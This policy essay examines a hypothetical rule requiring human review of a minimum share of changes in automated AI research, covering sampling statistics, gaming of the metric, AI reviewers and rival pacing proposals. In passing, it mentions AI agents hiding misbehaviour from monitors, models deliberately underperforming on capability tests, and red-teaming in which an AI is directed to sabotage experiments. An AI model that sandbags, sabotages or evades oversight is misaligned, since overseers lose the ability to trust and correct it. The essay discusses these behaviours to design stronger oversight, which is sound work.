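A regulator that wants people to keep reviewing automated AI research could set a minimum share of changes that must get a proper review. No frontier safety policy contains such a minimum, so the rule below is only an illustration:

> In each half-year, at least 90 per cent of a company's material changes must receive meaningful review. Outside assessors judge this on a random sample. If the company misses the minimum, it pauses the affected work until people have reviewed the changes.

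The threshold would affect any large training run, internal use or release that depends on changes without a meaningful review. Assessors would read the company's records and interview some of the reviewers. They would count a change as meaningfully reviewed only if its reviewer had the knowledge, time and authority to reject it and had used them in the review.

### The arithmetic

A sample can flatter a company by luck. If a company properly reviews 88 per cent of its changes, a sample of 200 may well show 90 per cent or more. The rule therefore needs a margin for error, and a 95 per cent confidence interval can supply one. The Wilson interval suits this case because it stays accurate when the share is close to 100 per cent. If a share *p* of *n* sampled changes pass, and *z* is 1.96, the lower end of the interval is:

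(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The company meets the rule if this lower end is at least 90 per cent.

| Passes out of 200 | Share | Lower end of the interval | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 95% | 91.0% | Met |
| 189 | 94.5% | 90.4% | Met |
| 188 | 94% | 89.8% | Not met |
| 186 | 93% | 88.6% | Not met |

In practice, the company needs a true share above 90 per cent to have a good chance of meeting the rule. The chance is about 2 per cent if the true share is exactly 90 per cent, 70 per cent if it is 95 per cent, and 98 per cent if it is 97 per cent. The required margin shrinks as the sample grows. In a sample of 50, all 50 would have to pass, while in a sample of 800, 737 passes (92.1 per cent) would be enough.

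In three samples out of ten, this rule would lead a regulator to pause a company whose true share is 95 per cent, which would be harsh. A regulator could instead order a pause only when the *upper* end of the interval is below 90 per cent, which requires 171 passes or fewer. Results from 172 to 188 don't show whether the true share is above or below 90 per cent, so the regulator should probably take a bigger sample.

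The sampling would be feasible. If judging one review takes an assessor two hours, 200 reviews take 400 hours. A company that makes 40 material changes a month makes only 240 in half a year, so the assessors could examine them all and would not need a confidence interval.

### How the minimum would limit the pace

If at least 90% of material changes must be meaningfully reviewed and reviewers can carry out *R* such reviews a month, the company can make at most *R* / 0.9 material changes a month. With 60 hours of expert time a month and four hours per review, reviewers can do 15 reviews, which allows 16 changes. A company that now makes 40 changes a month would have to find another 84 hours of expert time a month or hold back 24 changes.

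The rule would therefore tie the speed of research to the amount of careful review, and the limit would adjust automatically. If agents doubled the number of changes, the company would need twice as many reviews. If better tools halved the time a proper review takes, the same 60 hours would cover 30 reviews and allow 33 changes.

Requiring a minimum share of changes to be reviewed does not guarantee that reviewers find faults, so a regulator would also have to set a minimum for the share of faults they catch, measured by deliberately inserting defects.

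### Why 90 per cent?

Nobody has evidence that research is safe when people review 90 per cent of changes and dangerous when they review 85. Bodkin and colleagues say this problem affects all measures of automation and review, because someone has to decide which value means too much risk. They add that people may understand the work poorly while the figure stays stable, or well while it falls. Partly for this reason, they prefer comprehension audits, which give a yes-or-no result on whether the people responsible can explain the work.

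Other proposals for slowing AI research use rough numbers too. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests minimum shares of compute for certain uses but expects to adjust them as it measures the effects. A regulator could treat the share of reviewed changes the same way. It could collect the figure for a year without attaching consequences to it, compare it with the results of seeded defects and comprehension audits, and look for the level below which those results get worse. If the results decline steadily with no obvious break, choosing a threshold requires a judgement about how much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in faults.

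An arbitrary minimum also has some use as a fixed standard. A company that has promised human review of 90 per cent of changes can't let the share fall to 60 per cent over two years without clearly breaking its promise, as it could if it had promised only "appropriate" review.

### Reaching 90 per cent without more review

Once the share of reviewed changes has consequences, companies have a reason to raise it without improving the review. Suppose a company makes 40 material changes and properly reviews 30 of them, or 75 per cent. It could meet a higher threshold in several ways without improving its review.

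| What the company does | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Splits each of the 30 reviewed changes into four | 120 of 130 | 92% |
| Relabels seven unreviewed changes as immaterial | 30 of 33 | 91% |
| Calls 100 trivial changes material and reviews them in minutes | 130 of 140 | 93% |
| Rubber-stamps the other ten and deceives the assessors about eight | 38 of 40 | 95% |

Assessors can counter the first three by grouping changes by purpose, sampling changes that the company labelled immaterial, and removing trivial ones that it labelled material. To do this, they need access to everything the company did, including work it left off its list. Bodkin and colleagues concede that secret projects could escape an audit, but they think a project that needs a lot of compute would be hard to hide, because companies already track who uses compute.

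Rubber-stamping is harder to detect because the evidence of a careful review is easy to fake. An AI can write two pages of thoughtful comments for a reviewer who hasn't read the change. If 85 per cent of changes had a meaningful review and assessors wrongly passed two thirds of the rest, the measured share would be about 95 per cent. Assessors could ask reviewers to explain a change in person, and they would be able to identify the most blatant cases from the company's score on seeded defects. If nine in ten reviews look meaningful but reviewers catch only one seeded defect in ten, either the reviews are worse than they look or the defects are unusually hard to find.

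Even at an honest company, a minimum share would push reviewers who are short of time to review the quickest changes first, because that raises the share fastest. The unreviewed changes would then tend to be the long and difficult ones, where a fault is easiest to miss.

### The few changes that matter most

Suppose a company makes 1,000 material changes in half a year. Fifty of them alter reward functions or security controls, or are decisions to release a model. People properly review none of those 50 but all of the other 950. A typical sample of 200 would contain ten of the 50, which would fail, and 190 other changes, which would pass, so the company would meet the rule.

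Aviation had a similar problem with the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States, lets some of a manufacturer's employees make safety findings on the agency's behalf. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated about 87 per cent of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. The aircraft received every approval it needed, even though a system called MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

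The US transportation department's inspector general later found that FAA engineers had a limited understanding of MCAS, partly because Boeing had not presented it as a significant change. Congressional investigators also published a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did this work, in which 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. The FAA knew what share of the plans it had delegated, but that share didn't measure how well anyone had examined MCAS. The comparison is inexact because the FAA's figure measured who did the approving, while the specimen rule would measure how many approvals were meaningful. But a rule that gave MCAS the same weight as a new cabin fitting could also have been met without a meaningful review of MCAS.

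In 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegating approval of critical design features, rather than requiring the FAA to make a minimum share of approvals itself. A rule for AI research could also depend on the stakes. The figures here are again illustrative.

| Kind of change | Minimum share with meaningful review | How assessors check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions to start a large training run or to use or release a new model; changes to reward functions and security controls | 100% | Examine every one |
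| Other changes to training recipes, training data and safety tests | 90% | Random sample of 200 |
| All other material changes | 50% | Smaller random sample |

In the example of 1,000 changes, the company would immediately fail the minimum in the first row. Separate minimums would also let it spend less time reviewing changes where a fault would do little damage. The drawback is that a company could mislabel awkward changes to move them down a row. This would be harder if the row depended on which files a change touches or which decision it supports, rather than on the company's own estimate of the risk.

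### Do precise rules miss the real danger?

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former staff of leading AI companies. The interviews included questions about red lines for automated AI research, meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems.

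The main concern was that precise limits are easier to enforce but tend to measure the wrong thing. A forecaster at a non-profit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of AI improving itself out of control. A vague limit, such as "no autonomous self-improvement", describes the danger well, but nobody can measure it. An employee of a leading company called verification "a nightmare". Another researcher said a limit could apply too early and block useful work, or apply too late to be of use.

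These interviews show the range of opinions better than how common each one is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the sample was not random. The interviewees were also discussing limits on AI in general, and a minimum share of reviewed changes avoids one of their objections, which is that setting a limit on capabilities requires predicting when AI will become dangerous. A review minimum can apply from the start, because it requires little extra effort while people still do most of the work and constrains a company more as agents produce more changes.

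The share of reviewed changes is a proxy for whether people understand and control the research, which is harder to measure. Reviewers might carefully approve 95 per cent of the changes, one at a time, while nobody notices where the changes are leading together. For example, twenty sound improvements to a model's ability to work unsupervised could add up to a model that the company would never have chosen to build. Someone has to review the overall direction of the work as well as the individual changes, and the share of changes reviewed doesn't show whether anyone has done so.

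Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. One wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring, so that people could make informed decisions as events unfold. For review, this would mean publishing the share of changes reviewed, without requiring a pause when it falls below a minimum. An unlucky sample then wouldn't stop good research, and companies would have less reason to cheat. But nobody would be obliged to act on the figure. Another researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is a fair description of a fixed minimum. It is crude, but a company can't argue its way past it when a delay would hurt the company most.

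### Competitors who skip review

Suppose two companies each take ten days to complete a research cycle, and one adds a day of proper review. After a year, the reviewing company is at most about 33 days of work behind. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a month matters to them. One professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans".

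Anthropic's recent decisions show how competition can weaken a voluntary limit. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself adopted 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei described the 14 days as a first small step that the company may extend. Despite the pressure, Anthropic also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. A company might similarly set a voluntary minimum share of reviewed changes only as high as it thinks it can without falling behind its rivals.

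The usual answer is a law that binds all the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that the company calling for a slower pace was then winning the race. Some people doubt that any common limit is possible. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gives a general slowdown "zero chance", partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Yet according to Karpf, both Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably to Amodei's first proposal in September. Their responses don't commit them to anything, but a review minimum would also restrict companies much less than a pause, because they could keep training models as fast as they could properly review the changes.

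A national law would not bind foreign competitors. AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States, and that it would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. If that is right, the United States could keep its lead under a rule that delays each company by a month a year, at least for a while. The estimate is uncertain, and the delay would grow if agents became much faster and reviewers did not.

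### Could AI review count towards the share?

Companies that struggle to reach 90 per cent will want to count reviews by AI, and they have a good case. AI reviewers don't get tired, and a company can run more of them as its agents produce more code. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, an automatic check caught far more than people did. If a reviewer's job is to catch faults, it seems perverse to exclude the reviewer that catches more of them. A rule that counts only people could make research less safe if companies met it by moving money from good automatic checks to hurried human ones.

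An AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. A reviewer might catch 90 per cent of the defects that people plant to test it, but the faults left in an agent's own work are the ones the agent failed to notice, and a reviewer built on the same model may catch far fewer of those. Using a model from another company would help, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

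Another is that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks how easily people or other AI systems can catch an agent doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. In May, the institute had described how this might happen in a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, introduced in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* The December finding concerns agents that misbehave, so it doesn't show that AI reviewers are getting worse at finding ordinary bugs. It matters most if an agent hides something on purpose or the AI reviewer can't be trusted, which is also when a second opinion from a person would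 be most useful.

Bodkin and colleagues insist on human understanding. They note that even researchers who want to automate AI research completely regard its safety as an unsolved problem, and that people have to understand the code of the checking system itself. This position is cautious, and it may become expensive if AI reviewers keep improving while people fall further behind. But if AI reviews counted, a company could report that 100 per cent of its changes had been reviewed when no person had looked at any of them, and the minimum would no longer limit how far people could withdraw from the work.

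A regulator could require AI review of every change but count only human reviews towards the 90 per cent. For the least important changes, it could let AI review replace human review once the company had shown that the AI catches at least as many seeded defects as its staff do. Those defects should include sabotage as well as ordinary bugs, and an AI that misses the sabotage should not replace human reviewers. Chan and colleagues propose oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI to undermine its research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its oversight systems detect the attempt.

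### Other proposals for slowing AI research

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed a three-step plan: outside evaluators embedded in each company, an agreement among democratic countries and their companies to limit the pace of progress, and then coordination with other governments. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines five principles for legislation. One is the waiting period, and another amounts to a capability checkpoint, a level of ability that a company may not pass until its safety work has caught up. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the sequel, describes the checkpoint as a threshold that blocks the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security.

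Checkpoints address the danger more directly than a count of reviews, because they measure what the models can do. But somebody has to decide when safety has caught up, and a model might deliberately do badly on a test. AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could detect such underperformance by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

AI Futures Project also proposes two limits on the research itself, but recommends adopting only one. The first would make companies spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Because safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, companies would have to publish the results of their safety work and most of its code. A company that disguised capability research as safety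 research would then give it to its rivals. Auditors would also have to stop companies from evading the limit by buying AI-generated training data from outside.

The second would delay the use of each new model in AI research, perhaps until nine months after its training. The effect of a delay depends on how often new models appear. If a company finishes a better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of research for about 16 per cent of the time, and a 60-day wait for two thirds of the time. With a nine-month delay, researchers would always be working with a model about three generations old. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that even if six more generations separate us from AI that its makers can't stop, 14 days for each adds up to only 84 days. Häggström wants companies to stop altogether,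 but the calculation is also a fair criticism of a 14-day wait if the goal is only to gain time.

| Limit | What it constrains | What outsiders must check | How a company might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of reviewed changes | What goes through, and the pace if reviewers are scarce | Whether changes are material and reviews meaningful | Relabelling and sham reviews |
| Capability checkpoint | The pace, once models reach a set ability | What models can do, and whether safety has kept up | Models that underperform on tests |
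| Minimum compute for customers and safety | The pace, at all times | What each chip is doing | Buying data, or disguising capability research |
| Delay before a new model does research | The pace, more so when progress is fast | Which model did which work | Disputes about what counts as research |

These proposals slow research most at different times. According to AI Futures Project, fixed shares of compute gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, although time would be more valuable later. A delay has more effect when each model is much better than the last. A review minimum would slow companies most when agents' output outgrows the supply of reviewers. That will often be when research is moving fastest, unless the extra output is mostly changes that aren't material.

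The three limits on pace would not improve review by themselves. During a 90-day wait, older models could keep changing training recipes that nobody reads, and a company limited to 5 per cent of its compute could use it for experiments that nobody checks. The limits would give reviewers more time, but a company might use that time either to improve review or to employ fewer reviewers. Conversely, a company with plenty of expert reviewers could meet a 90 per cent minimum and still advance faster than governments could respond. IFP considers "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. It supports some preparation now but warns against slowing AI lightly.

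To enforce a delay, auditors must decide whether an agent's activity counts as AI research, and to enforce a review minimum, they must decide whether a change is material. Both jobs require long-term access to a company's records and staff, which Anthropic has begun giving to embedded evaluators, so those evaluators could start preparing for any of these limits. They could try the specimen rule on 200 past changes before it becomes binding, with two of them judging each change separately. If they often disagreed about which reviews were meaningful, the definition would need more work before a company had to pause anything because of it.
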